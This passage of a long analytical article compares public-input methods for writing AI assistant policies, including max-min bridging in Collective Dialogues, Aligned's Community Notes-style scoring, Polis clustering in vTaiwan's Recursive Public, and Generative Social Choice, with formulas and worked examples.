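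Some of that gap is probably noise, since the Remesh datasets have only about six usable votes per statement and the test hid 15% of them. Lequeu and colleagues also left out one component of STUMP, so Remesh's own software may do better. But an error half that size could move a statement far up or down a ranking by minimum agreement. The published support figures don't have this problem, because participants vote directly on the clauses in the last stage.

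### Scoring an answer by its minimum

The score is called max-min bridging agreement. If a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with an answer, a₂ the share of the second, and so on for N groups, the score is:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

The software then selects the answers with the highest b, hence "max-min". In the vaccine trial, one question was how an assistant should respond when medical consensus is lacking or debate is widespread. The answers in the table below each had 55% agreement overall. The columns give the percentage agreeing by age, religion and sex, then the lowest figure (the CDC is the main US public health agency).

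| Answer | Under 34 | 33–54 | 55+ | Religious | Not religious | Men | Women | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | 46 | 56 | 63 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Say that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 51 | 56 | 55 | 51 |
| Steer clear of the topic and leave it to professionals | 55 | 52 | 57 | 53 | 57 | 59 | 51 | 51 |
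| People should not take the vaccine until there have been proper human studies | 57 | 57 | 51 | 57 | 53 | 57 | 54 | 51 |

Total support doesn't distinguish these answers. Ranking them by their lowest support among these groups only puts the CDC answer last, because fewer than half of the under-34s agreed with it. That group had 82 people, so the five-point gap between the CDC answer and the others is about four people, and many of the group's votes were predictions.

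Scoring answers by their lowest group support also gives "set out the arguments" and "steer clear of the topic" the same score, although an assistant can't do both. The rule scores each answer separately, so it doesn't account for contradictions between them. If contradictory answers both score well, GPT-4 and the facilitators have to resolve the conflict.

### From an answer to a clause

For each question, GPT-4 summarises the ideas in the top-scoring answers. In response to a second prompt, it then writes clauses based on the summary, the answers and two sample clauses. The samples are meant to show what a good clause looks like, but they also contain opinions. Under one, the assistant should help users engage with politics "rather than persuading them towards a particular viewpoint".

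In the vaccine trial, GPT-4 wrote a clause called "Provide Reputable Sources", which told the assistant to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The software then chose the answer that best supported this clause. When users clearly intend to use vaccine information to make a decision about their health, the participant who gave that answer wanted the assistant to prioritise reputable medical sources and emphasise the importance of consulting a professional.

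GPT-4 rated how strongly the answer entailed the clause, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave it 0.8. The answer's max-min bridging agreement was 0.6. Multiplying the two gives the clause's justification score:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The clause leaves out the participant's condition about a health decision and the advice to see a professional, and it adds the links and the peer-reviewed studies. The score of 0.48 doesn't reflect these changes, since a faithful clause based on an answer with 48% agreement in its weakest group would score the same. The facilitators see the original answer beside each clause, so they could notice the changes.

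The facilitators also have a great deal of choice. GPT-4 typically writes 30 to 40 clauses, and they pick 7 to 15 that they consider diverse, coherent and well justified. Two careful teams could therefore produce quite different policies from the same ranked list. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest a detailed facilitation guide, more automation and greater transparency.

Expert revision can add material that no participant suggested. An early draft of the medical policy required the assistant to use "trusted sources" without defining them. A doctor who reviewed the draft proposed ranking the sources, and the facilitators wrote the ranking into a new clause. Guidelines from medical societies came first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of earlier studies), single randomised trials, observational studies and, last, doctors' opinions.

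This probably improved the policy, because a model can follow a ranking much more consistently than the word "trusted". But the clause got only 64% support in the final vote, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. Some voters may have disliked seeing doctors' opinions at the bottom of the ranking. In the vaccine policy, 94% supported a clause telling the assistant always to suggest consulting a medical professional.

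The same ranking got 73% support in the vaccine policy, where the clause also explained that medical experts who have reviewed all the research develop the society guidelines. That explanation may have helped, though the voters and the topic were also different. In either case, the final vote only measured support, and no clause needed a minimum level to stay in.

### Three trials with the US public

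The team ran the whole process three times with Americans recruited through Prolific. Each run took around two weeks, and recruiting participants cost about $10,000.

| Policy | Participants | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Support in the least supportive group | Support for individual clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% | 63–81% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% | 76–94% |
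| Vaccine information | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% | 64–95% |

For the final vote, the team measured support in 19 groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education or political party. Four groups tied for the lowest support for the medical policy: women, Black participants, non-religious participants and people with no more than a high-school education. Support for the vaccine policy was lowest among Republicans, at 72%, compared with 87% among Democrats.

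Across the dialogues, 87% of participants found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, and 75% said they would trust the process to produce a policy that reflects informed public consensus.

High support for the finished text doesn't show that it was the best text available, because the voters saw only one. If 75% of people support the medical policy but 85% would support it without its three least popular clauses, a vote on the full version won't reveal that the shorter one would have more support. The vote also counts someone who merely tolerates the policy the same as someone who thinks it excellent. The result also depends somewhat on how the team asks. Participants said whether they supported the policy before and after rating its clauses, and support rose every time, although the text was the same.

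A better test would draft a second policy from the same answers, ranked by total agreement, and ask the 1,000 voters which policy they preferred. Remesh already asks people to choose between pairs of answers, so this would not need new technology. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the trials whether the minimum rule did better than a simple count would have.

The sample also liked AI more than the public did. In the medical trial, 31% of voters were more excited than concerned about AI, and 26% were more concerned than excited. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, these shares were 10% and 52%. Support for the policy was 87% among the excited participants, 78% among those who were equally excited and concerned, and 54% among the concerned. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be as much as 10 points lower than they measured. Weighting the three support figures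 by Pew's shares gives about 66% instead of 75%, assuming the sample and the public don't differ in any other way that matters.

### Which views the minimum shuts out

A statement's score is its lowest support in any group, so a statement that nine groups support at 90% and one supports at 40% scores 40%. A statement with 45% support in all ten groups ranks above it, even though most people in every group don't support it. One listed group, however small, can therefore keep out a statement that every other group strongly supports.

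Scoring each statement by its weakest support among the listed groups protects minorities from policies they hate, which is a large part of the rule's appeal. But it doesn't help a group pass a policy that another listed group opposes. If Black participants overwhelmingly asked for a clause on racial bias in medicine and most Republicans disagreed, the clause would score badly.

Selecting statements by their weakest group support protects only the groups on the list. The team did not group people by their attitude to AI when it measured support for its policies. If it had, the medical policy's lowest group support would have been 54%, not 70%, and the least supportive group would have been people with the attitude that Pew found in a majority of Americans.

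Broad categories can also hide disagreement. In the war trial, Jewish participants made up 2% of the sample and Muslim participants 1%, and the team counted both among the "non-Christian religious". A clause could divide them sharply without the group's average showing it. The team required every group in the final vote to have at least 100 members, which guards against chance results. With 1,000 voters, a group therefore had to be about a tenth of the sample to have its own figure. Combinations such as young Republicans or Black women did not have one either.

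The list also left out people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. OpenAI attributes their defeat to majority voting, but selecting by minimum group support would not have helped them either. If they made up 5% of every age band, party and religion, a clause they all rejected could still have 95% support in every listed group. One clause of the war policy, for instance, requires the assistant to refuse information on making weapons when someone could use it to hurt people, and 90% of voters supported it.

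Listing these participants as a group would have given them close to a veto over the weapons clause, since almost none of them would agree with it. Few people would want that, but by leaving them off the list the team made a moral judgement that their objection should count for less than a Republican's or a non-believer's. A process can also infer its groups from how people vote, as Aligned and the Recursive Public did.

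*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared how many people different selection rules left unrepresented, using answers from a Remesh dialogue about protest in the United States. It counted participants as unrepresented if they approved of none of the selected answers. On the two divisive questions, selecting answers by their lowest approval across five political groups left fewer people unrepresented than selecting by total approval, which did no better than picking answers at random. Selecting by lowest group approval usually left more people unrepresented than rules designed to choose a proportional set.

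Most of the votes in that dataset were predictions, but Hafid and colleagues found the same pattern in a virtual UK citizens' assembly with complete votes. Their results support the claim that bridging treats minorities better than popularity does, but not the stronger claim that it gives every substantial minority something it agrees with.

### An adjustable formula

Konya and colleagues recognise that their measure captures a narrow idea of consensus, since it ignores the size of the groups and lets the least agreeable one decide. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, they propose a more flexible score, R:

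R = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_N a_N) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

Here a₁ is again the first group's agreement, and w₁ is the weight that the formula gives to that group. The weight of any group j is:

wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β

Here, b is the lowest agreement in any group, sⱼ is group j's share of the population and e is about 2.718. R is a weighted average of the groups' agreement, and alpha (α) and beta (β) control the weights.

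Alpha sets how far the score leans towards the least supportive group. When alpha is zero, a group's level of agreement has no effect on its weight. As alpha rises, every group above the minimum loses weight, until only the least supportive one counts. Beta sets how much a group's size affects its weight. When beta is 1, weight is proportional to size, and when it is 0, size has no effect. At one half, a group four times as large as another has twice its weight.

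Suppose a population has two groups, and 90% of the larger group agrees with a statement but only 40% of the smaller one does. The larger group makes up 80% of the population. The score of this statement depends heavily on the settings:

| α | β | What R measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Overall agreement | 80% |
| 0 | ½ | Average weighted by the square root of group size | 73% |
| 5 | ½ | Softened minimum with square-root weights | 47% |
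| 5 | 0 | Softened minimum | 44% |
| Towards infinity | 0 | Max-min bridging agreement | 40% |

A rival statement with 60% agreement in both groups would score 60% under every setting. It would lose under the first two settings in the table and win under the other three. With beta at zero, the winner changes when alpha passes about 0.8.

The formula would let a team weaken a single group's veto without abandoning bridging. It would not help people outside the listed groups, because it starts from the same list. It would also give whoever sets alpha and beta considerable power over which statements are selected, and those settings are much harder to explain to participants than "the lowest figure counts". The team used only the plain minimum in its three trials and treats the best choice of measure as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

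The team also suggests using bridging only during the discussion, to show participants where they already agree, and then choosing clauses by a count of approval. This might help with questions on which no consensus exists but the assistant must still do something, which the current process does not handle directly.

### From public goals to a training signal

A developer with a finished policy still has to get a model to follow it. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) designed a way to turn public input into a score for a model's replies, which a developer could use in training. They argue that people's opinions about replies mix their goals with their predictions of what a reply will do. For example, someone may want an assistant to keep a user in a health crisis alive but, lacking medical training, prefer a reply that would make matters worse.

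The project therefore asked the public for goals and experts for ways to reach them. It covered three kinds of mental health question, from requests for facts to emergencies. About 300 Americans took part in a dialogue about the outcomes an assistant should bring about or avoid and the values it should respect. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the answers that had high max-min bridging agreement, and seven mental health professionals reworded them.

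About 300 more Americans voted on the result. An objective was kept only if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in its least supportive group. Unlike in the 2023 process, the vote could remove items, which is a clear improvement. Six of the eleven clauses in the 2023 medical policy had less than 75% support and would have failed under this rule.

The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question. For instance, one objective was for the user to avoid impulsive actions, and a matching rule barred the assistant from offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to break up with their partner.

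The language model GPT-4o rates a reply on each rule from −1 (breaks the rule) to 1 (follows it), and the reply's score is a weighted average of these ratings. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expect it to help achieve an objective minus the share who expect it to do harm, averaged over the objectives. A reply that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

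The team tested the method on 65 replies, and the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the replies served the objectives. This result is promising, but the test was small. Weighting the rules made almost no difference, since the correlation was 0.83 when every rule counted equally. The project did not train a model with the scores.

Public support for the three sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, and no group fell below 92%. The list of groups was longer than before and now included household income, use of AI and attitude to AI. Konya and colleagues compare this support with the 76% for mental health guidance in the earlier process, and suggest that people agree more easily on objectives than on policies.

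They are probably right, but partly because some of the objectives are very hard to oppose. Hardly anyone objects to a user gaining "a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis". People disagree more about how an assistant should talk to someone in distress, and the public did not vote on the rules for that. Not putting those rules to a vote is reasonable when the dispute is about what works. But the rule on unsolicited advice also favours a user's independence over frankness, and people who would prefer a blunter assistant had no say in it.

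### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, a team including Konya and Schirch applied the method, previously used for chatbot policy, to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilders, and divided the participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group held its own dialogue, and then about 120 people took part in a joint one.

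Because Palestinian citizens of Israel were a separate third group, their low support alone could hold back a statement. If the only groups had been "Israelis" and "Palestinians", Palestinian citizens of Israel would have been a minority within one of them and could not have done this. Using the minimum support across groups also gave each group the same influence on the result, although the groups had different numbers of participants.

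Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe two changes to the earlier process in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They had noticed that selecting statements by their lowest support across many groups can exclude one that bridges the main divide because the software predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one age band or religious group dislikes it. So they also selected statements with the method behind Community Notes, which infers the sides from the votes, and kept any statement that passed either test. In the final vote, every participant voted on every statement, and the results included no predictions. Israeli and Palestinian representatives jointly reviewed the questions, the drafted statements and the results.

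The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. Participants ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. They also agreed on five messages to people in the region. The message calling for an end to occupation and settlement expansion had 84% agreement in its least supportive group, the lowest of the ten statements.

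Konya and colleagues also worry that bridging favours vague or "anodyne" statements. "Recognize both sides' trauma" fits that description fairly well, but the demand about occupation does not, so the rule can select a concrete and contested statement when participants agree on it. However, these participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so their agreement is weak evidence of what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept.

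The follow-up project, ALLMEP's *AI Pulse*, extends the dialogues to the wider Israeli and Palestinian publics, again on Remesh. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), it began with 420 peacebuilders and reached the Israeli public in 2025, where it found openness to regional normalisation that includes recognition of a Palestinian state. ALLMEP planned to start a parallel process with the Palestinian public that June. It first had to build an online panel with Remesh, because the West Bank and Gaza had no nationally representative panel to recruit from.

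## Aligned and the Recursive Public: finding support across groups inferred from votes

Collective Dialogues could protect only the groups that somebody had listed. Aligned and the Recursive Public also looked for statements with support across different groups, but they used software to find the groups. The software groups people who often vote alike, regardless of age, party or religion, so it may pick up a division that nobody thought to list, such as one between people who trust AI and people who fear it.

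### How Aligned scored guidelines

Ethan Shaotran, Ido Pesok and Sam Jones built Aligned at their company, Energize AI. Participants proposed guidelines for AI on a website and rated one another's. According to an attendee's notes, *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an AI system refined each proposal before others rated it, apparently to avoid partisan language. This probably helped people judge an idea without reacting to whoever seemed to be behind it, but it could also change the idea. For example, a guideline against "woke lectures" might become one against unrequested moral advice, which people of any party could support for different reasons.

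The team took its scoring method from Community Notes, which OpenAI had named as an inspiration in its call for applications. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) explains that users of X can rate a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Aligned's software counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and any other rating as 0.

The method, matrix factorisation, explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each person and each item. In the code that Energize AI (2023) published, the predicted rating of guideline j by participant i is:

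pᵢⱼ = μ + uᵢ + gⱼ + vᵢwⱼ

Here μ is the general level of approval, uᵢ is the participant's leniency (how readily they approve of guidelines in general) and gⱼ is the guideline's own score. The last term multiplies the participant's viewpoint, vᵢ, by the guideline's slant, wⱼ. It raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

The software estimates viewpoints from the ratings instead of using predefined ones. It assigns random numbers to new participants and guidelines, then adjusts all the numbers slightly, up to 10,000 times, to bring its predictions closer to the real ratings. People who like the same guidelines are assigned similar viewpoints. The resulting line may resemble left and right in politics, but it could be any division that explains the ratings well.

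The bridging test uses only gⱼ, the guideline's own score. This score raises the prediction for everyone by the same amount, so it can't account for a guideline that one side likes and the other dislikes. The viewpoint term captures this one-sided support because it pushes the two sides' predictions in opposite directions.

Suppose ten people have rated three guidelines. Eight have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. The general level is 0.4 and nobody is especially lenient.

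| Guideline | Larger side | Smaller side | Overall support | Slant (w) | Own score (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | −0.125 | 0.475 |

For guideline B, the software has to predict 1 on the larger side and 0 on the smaller one. An own score of 0.1 and a slant of 0.5 give those predictions, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Guideline C has the same overall support as B, but its own score is nearly five times as high because its supporters come from both sides. The example leaves out a penalty on large numbers, which would lower these scores a little.

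A guideline enters Aligned's "constitution", the finished list, if its score is above 0.375, at least five people have rated it, and at least 80% of them found it helpful. Guidelines A and C would get in, but B would not.

Under these settings, a guideline's own score depends on how it does compared with the others. If everyone rated every guideline helpful, the penalty would make the software divide the approval about equally among the general level, the raters' leniency and the guidelines' own scores. Each guideline would score about 0.32, so the constitution would be empty. But five favourable ratings could be enough to admit a guideline, because the code treats a score based on five ratings the same as one based on 500.

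Each participant also has only one viewpoint number, so the model can represent just one line of disagreement. If people divide mainly by party, the model will probably place them by party. A religious minority spread evenly over both parties would not show up on that line, and a guideline's own score could still be high even if every member of that minority disliked it.

### Aligned's 93%

*Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% overall support. This is higher than the 75% to 81% support for the policies from Collective Dialogues, partly because Aligned's rule excludes every guideline below 80%. Most clauses of the Collective Dialogues medical policy would have been excluded by that rule.

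If the 93% comes from the same ratings that decided which guidelines were included, it is probably also a little too high, because guidelines that happened to get sympathetic raters were more likely to pass. A vote by new participants on the finished list would have corrected for this.

The abstract does not break the figure down by group, so 93% could mean nearly equal support everywhere or much weaker support in one small group. In its lessons from the programme, OpenAI gives a figure for support across parties for Collective Dialogues but not for Aligned. The code includes an optional step that fetches participants' demographic data from Prolific, so the team had a way to check whether the sides it inferred matched ordinary political or social groups.

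### An agenda set by participants

The Recursive Public adapted the process used by vTaiwan, a volunteer community that emerged after Taiwan's Sunflower Movement, a wave of protest in 2014. vTaiwan picks an issue and identifies the people affected, collects opinions on Polis, brings stakeholders together to discuss the most disputed points, and turns the results into draft rules or a report. In a dispute over Uber, the community made sure that Uber drivers, taxi drivers, passengers and policymakers all took part. vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* reports that 80% of the community's cases have led to decisive government action.

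For the OpenAI project, vTaiwan worked with Chatham House, a British think tank, and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. The results of their pilot did not go to a parliament that could act on them. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How Public Participation Can Improve AI Governance*, vTaiwan's Jia-Wei Cui writes that participants saw a rare chance to influence a company like OpenAI but doubted that developers would take their views seriously.

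The team recruited 528 people for an international group, 327 for an international youth group and 212 in Taiwan, although Devine and colleagues also write that "700+" people took part in the online consultations. They recruited through newsletters, social media and personal contacts. People in the international group came from 52 countries, but 52% were from the UK, about 65% were men and about half worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues defend this by saying that vTaiwan tries to include the relevant voices, not to represent a population. Recruiting this way is reasonable for finding arguments, but it makes the vote percentages a poor guide to what the wider public thinks.

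mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) records that the opening question was "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?" This was much broader than a question about chatbot replies. Participants largely agreed on sharing AI's benefits widely, limiting its environmental impact and regulating data collection. They largely rejected proposals for a world government or a global agency to supervise AI.

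The plan was to pass disputed subjects on to a second, narrower round. The youth and Taiwan groups discussed what principles should guide AI on subjects such as women's and LGBTQ rights, and whether its answers should depend on local culture. This topic closely matches a question on OpenAI's original list, so the participants' own priorities probably had little influence on the choice. A participant who wanted AI's profits shared more widely could now propose this and win broad agreement, but there was still no way for the proposal to become guidance for a model. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a longer project to test how the results of one round can feed into another.

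### How Polis finds groups and ranks statements

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. According to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), the software fills in the missing votes with estimates, then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which people's votes differ most. This gives each participant a position on a flat map.

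K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It places a few centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Polis ranks statements by group-informed consensus, which multiplies together the estimated agreement in each group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the calculation, which for N groups is:

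C = (A₁ + 1)/(V₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(V₂ + 2) × … × (A_N + 1)/(V_N + 2)

A₁ is the number of people in the first group who agree with the statement, and V₁ is the number in that group who voted on it. Suppose 48 people in one group and eight in another vote on each of two statements. The first statement has 47 supporters in the larger group and two in the smaller one, so it scores 48/50 × 3/10, or about 0.29. The second has 40 supporters in the larger group and six in the smaller one. That is three fewer in total, but it scores higher, at 41/50 × 7/10, or about 0.57.

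The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when a group has cast few votes. This is statistically sensible, but it weakens that group's objections. If three members of a group vote on a statement and all disagree, the group's estimate multiplies the score by 0.2. If 30 members vote and all disagree, it multiplies the score by about 0.03.

Multiplying the groups' support also favours different statements from taking the minimum, which is what Collective Dialogues did. Blair and colleagues imagine two groups containing 70% and 30% of the voters, and a statement that 60% of all voters support. With 100 voters, the minimum is highest when 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one agree, which is 60% of each. The product, leaving aside the added 1 and 2, is highest when 30 people from each group agree. Polis could therefore rank a statement supported by only 43% of the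 larger group and everyone in the smaller one above a statement supported by 60% of each.

### What the Recursive Public found

Devine and colleagues counted the statements with at least 70% agreement, which they call firm consensus, and those with at least 90%:

| Participants | Subject | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Priorities for AI | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
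| Youth | Human rights and local culture | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| Taiwan | Human rights and local culture | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

These figures measure overall agreement. The report's text gives no group-informed consensus scores, so we can't tell from it how much the top statements owed to support across groups. In the international round, there was also less to bridge, because the question was so broad that Polis's map did not separate people clearly. The team turned to Talk to the City, which uses LLMs to extract arguments and group them by meaning instead of grouping the people who made them.

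In OpenAI's transcript of the demo day, the team gives examples of statements that divided people. International participants disagreed about whether to pursue superintelligence and whether to concentrate on risks to human survival. In Taiwan, a statement about a comedian using ChatGPT to write jokes about LGBTQ groups split opinion.

The youth group's count includes only agreement, which makes its result look like almost total disagreement. For example, 55 people agreed that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights in different countries and 207 disagreed, so nearly four in five of those who took a side rejected the idea. If someone had written the opposite statement, that ChatGPT should give the same answers everywhere, it might well have counted as a point of firm consensus.

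The team also had Anthropic's Claude sort the youth group's statements into themes and report the votes for each. The report describes "strong alignment" between Claude's summaries and those of human analysts, but Claude's vote totals cannot be right. It listed 86, 104 and 13 "disagree" votes for its three themes, while the statement about women's rights alone had 207. The themes may still be reasonable, but these totals can't be used to compare support for them.

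### Inferred groups and listed groups

Collective Dialogues had not listed people worried about AI as a group, and inferring groups from votes could have helped them. If enough statements had divided participants by their attitude to AI, Polis might have grouped the worried ones together and given that group its own factor in the score.

But the groups depend on which statements people vote on. If participants write 40 statements about religion and two about trust in AI, the software will probably group them by religion. Whoever writes the statements, including the team that supplies the first ones, therefore has some influence over which minorities get protection. The Computational Democracy Project, which is behind Polis, warns that its measure can vary significantly with the choice of groups, and its *Opinion Group* adds that there is no one "right way" to detect them.

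A minority that votes little may also not form a group. When someone has voted on only three statements, most of their row in the table is estimated, and they may be placed in a group they would disagree with. Aligned has a similar weakness because its software gives every rating equal weight when fitting the model that predicts ratings. Someone who rates 100 guidelines therefore counts 20 times as much as someone who rates five, so the most active participants largely determine where the line of disagreement runs.

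A list of groups has an advantage here because a team can recruit more members of a quiet group and check their support separately. Inferred groups would do little to represent the people who thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers, because Polis typically finds only two or three groups and would probably place a small bloc that differs on a handful of statements inside one of them.

Blair and colleagues propose dividing the participants in many ways instead of using a single set of groups. To score a statement, their method takes each of the other statements in turn and divides the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. It measures how well the statement being scored bridges each division and averages the results, so a division that matters on only a few statements still has some effect on the score.

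They tested their measures on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, and found them significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's approach. This is a clear improvement for consultations where most people see only some of the statements. However, the average still depends on which statements people write. Ten versions of the same statement about religion would count as ten divisions, so participants could increase the weight of a dispute by posting about it repeatedly.

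### Does bridging favour vague statements?

Klingefjord and colleagues objected that bridging favours vague statements, and Konya's team shares the concern. Each detail in a statement gives somebody a reason to oppose it, and under a rule that multiplies the groups' levels of support or takes the lowest, objections concentrated in one group can be enough to give the statement a low score.

For example, the youth group agreed by 144 votes to 106 that AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions in their answers. Yet a large majority opposed giving different answers on women's rights in different countries. Many people seem to have liked the general idea until a statement named a right it might affect.

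Cui lists "higher cultural sensitivity" in AI systems among the points of consensus in Taiwan. But when about 40 people met there in person, they argued at length about whether models should adapt their output to the place where people use them. People on both sides of that argument can favour cultural sensitivity, so their agreement on it did not settle the dispute.

Devine and colleagues conclude that consensus on broad questions may break down when people face narrower decisions. Consensus fell from 79% of statements in the international group to 4% in the youth group, which fits that view. But the Taiwan group reached 57% on the same narrow subject, so breadth is probably only part of the explanation, since the groups also differed in who took part and which statements they wrote.

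Supporters of bridging can reply that guidance for an assistant used by very different people should rest on what they can all accept. If they agree on only a few general principles, a more detailed text would impose one side's view on the other. This is a good argument against turning a narrow majority's opinion into a rule for everyone. But the assistant still has to answer when someone in a very religious country asks about women's rights. If its guideline only calls for cultural sensitivity, what that means will depend on the developer or the model, and the company can still claim public support for the result.

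A proposal can win broad support without being vague. Most people at the meeting in Taiwan agreed that users should be able to switch the output, a specific feature that a developer could build. This feature offers something to people on both sides of the argument about local answers.

Testing guidelines before the final selection would help too. Weights & Biases describes a step in Aligned that checks whether guidelines are practical for steering an AI. This check could compare a model's replies with and without a guideline and reject the guideline if the replies hardly change. Participants could then see the replies before voting, so people who interpret a guideline differently would find out before they approve it.

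Smaller communities might also agree on more detail than the general public. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a tool that lets a community write its own constitution on Polis, keeping only principles with high support in every opinion group. This would suit people who want an assistant that follows their own customs, though members may disagree about those customs too. One of the tool's sample principles is that the AI should "understand and respect local cultural norms", which is no more specific than the wording Taiwan's participants agreed on.

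## Generative Social Choice: a proportional set of statements instead of one consensus

Generative Social Choice produces a slate, a fixed number of statements chosen together to represent a population's range of views. The statements may contradict one another, whereas the bridging projects look for wording that people on all sides accept.

Sara Fish, David Parkes, Ariel Procaccia, Gili Rusak, Itai Shapira and Manuel Wüthrich of Harvard designed the method with Paul Gölz, then at the Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute. They first assume that an LLM can answer two kinds of question perfectly, and prove that a procedure using those answers gives a fair slate of statements. They then measure how well a real LLM answers the questions.

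### Predicting ratings and writing statements

The discriminative query, DISC(i, a), returns a number, uᵢ(a), for how participant i would rate statement a, even if the participant has never seen it.

The generative query, GEN(S, r), asks the LLM for a new statement. Given a group S and a number r, the LLM should consider every possible statement on the topic and return the one whose r-th highest rating within the group is greatest.

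The resulting statement depends heavily on r. In a group of 20, setting r to 20 means that only the lowest rating counts, so the LLM should look for something all 20 can accept. Collective Dialogues uses a similar minimum, but across demographic groups instead of individuals. Setting r to 1 gives a statement that fits one person perfectly, whatever the other 19 think of it. With r at 5, five people should like the statement very much, and the other 15 may hate it.

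The team's surveys asked how far a statement captured the person's full opinion, not just whether they agreed with it. Someone who agrees that chatbots should be respectful, but mainly worries about their personal data, would then give "chatbots should be respectful" a middling rating. If the surveys had asked only about agreement, nearly everyone would have given that statement top marks, and a slate with five versions of it would have looked perfectly fair.

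### Balanced justified representation

With n participants and k statements, a group needs n/k members to deserve a statement. For 100 participants and five statements, a group needs 20 members.

The fairness condition, balanced justified representation, begins by matching every participant to one statement on the slate. The matching, ω, has to be balanced, so each statement represents n/k people, rounded up or down if necessary. A slate meets the condition if some balanced matching exists for which no group S, statement a and rating θ satisfy all three of these:

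|S| ≥ n/k

uᵢ(a) ≥ θ for every person i in S

uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for every person i in S

The condition is violated if a group is large enough to deserve a statement, all its members rate some statement a at θ or above, and every member is matched to a statement they rate below θ. Statement a can be any statement, including one that nobody has written, so the condition avoids the weakness that the team member described at the demo day.

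The condition protects more than one member of each group. Suppose 60 of the 100 people would rate some statement "perfectly". If 20 of them were matched to statements that they rated lower, those 20 would form a group with a valid complaint. So at most 19 of the 60 can be matched to statements they rated lower, though that is still nearly a third of them.

Without the balance requirement, a slate could meet the condition and still be badly out of proportion. Fish and colleagues imagine three people choosing three statements, where two people share one view and the third holds another. A slate with one statement for the pair and two for the third person gives everyone a statement they like, but it gives two-thirds of the space to one-third of the people. Balance rules this out because, with three statements for three people, each statement can represent only one person.

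They use another example to show why they did not borrow an existing fairness condition that adds up each person's ratings for the whole slate. Suppose two statements must be chosen to represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that fits them very well, which they rate 3 and the other person rates 0. Both people rate two blander statements 2. Adding up ratings favours the bland pair, since each person gets 2 + 2 = 4 from it and only 3 + 0 = 3 from the specific pair, but the bland pair doesn't express either person's view accurately. Balanced justified representation accepts only the specific pair, because each person is half the population and so deserves one of the two statements. Vague statements, which worried critics of bridging, therefore have less of an advantage here, provided people rate them lower than statements that fit them well.

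### Process 1, round by round

Process 1 in the paper adds one statement per round. It uses the generative query to find the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating among the people not yet represented is greatest. It then uses the discriminative query to find the n/k people who like that statement most, counts them as represented and removes them, so nobody is left after k rounds.

Suppose six people need three statements about how far a chatbot should adapt to its user, so each statement represents two people. They rate how fully each statement captures their opinion, from 0 to 4. To keep the example short, there are only four possible statements:

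| Statement | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must not keep personal data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Users decide how far the chatbot adapts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The chatbot must never bend facts to please a user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Chatbots should be respectful | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Round one compares the statements by their second-highest ratings, which are 4, 3, 1 and 2. The statement on personal data wins, and Ana and Ben leave. Among the remaining four people, the second-highest ratings are 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the statement on users' control wins, and Cleo and Dan leave.

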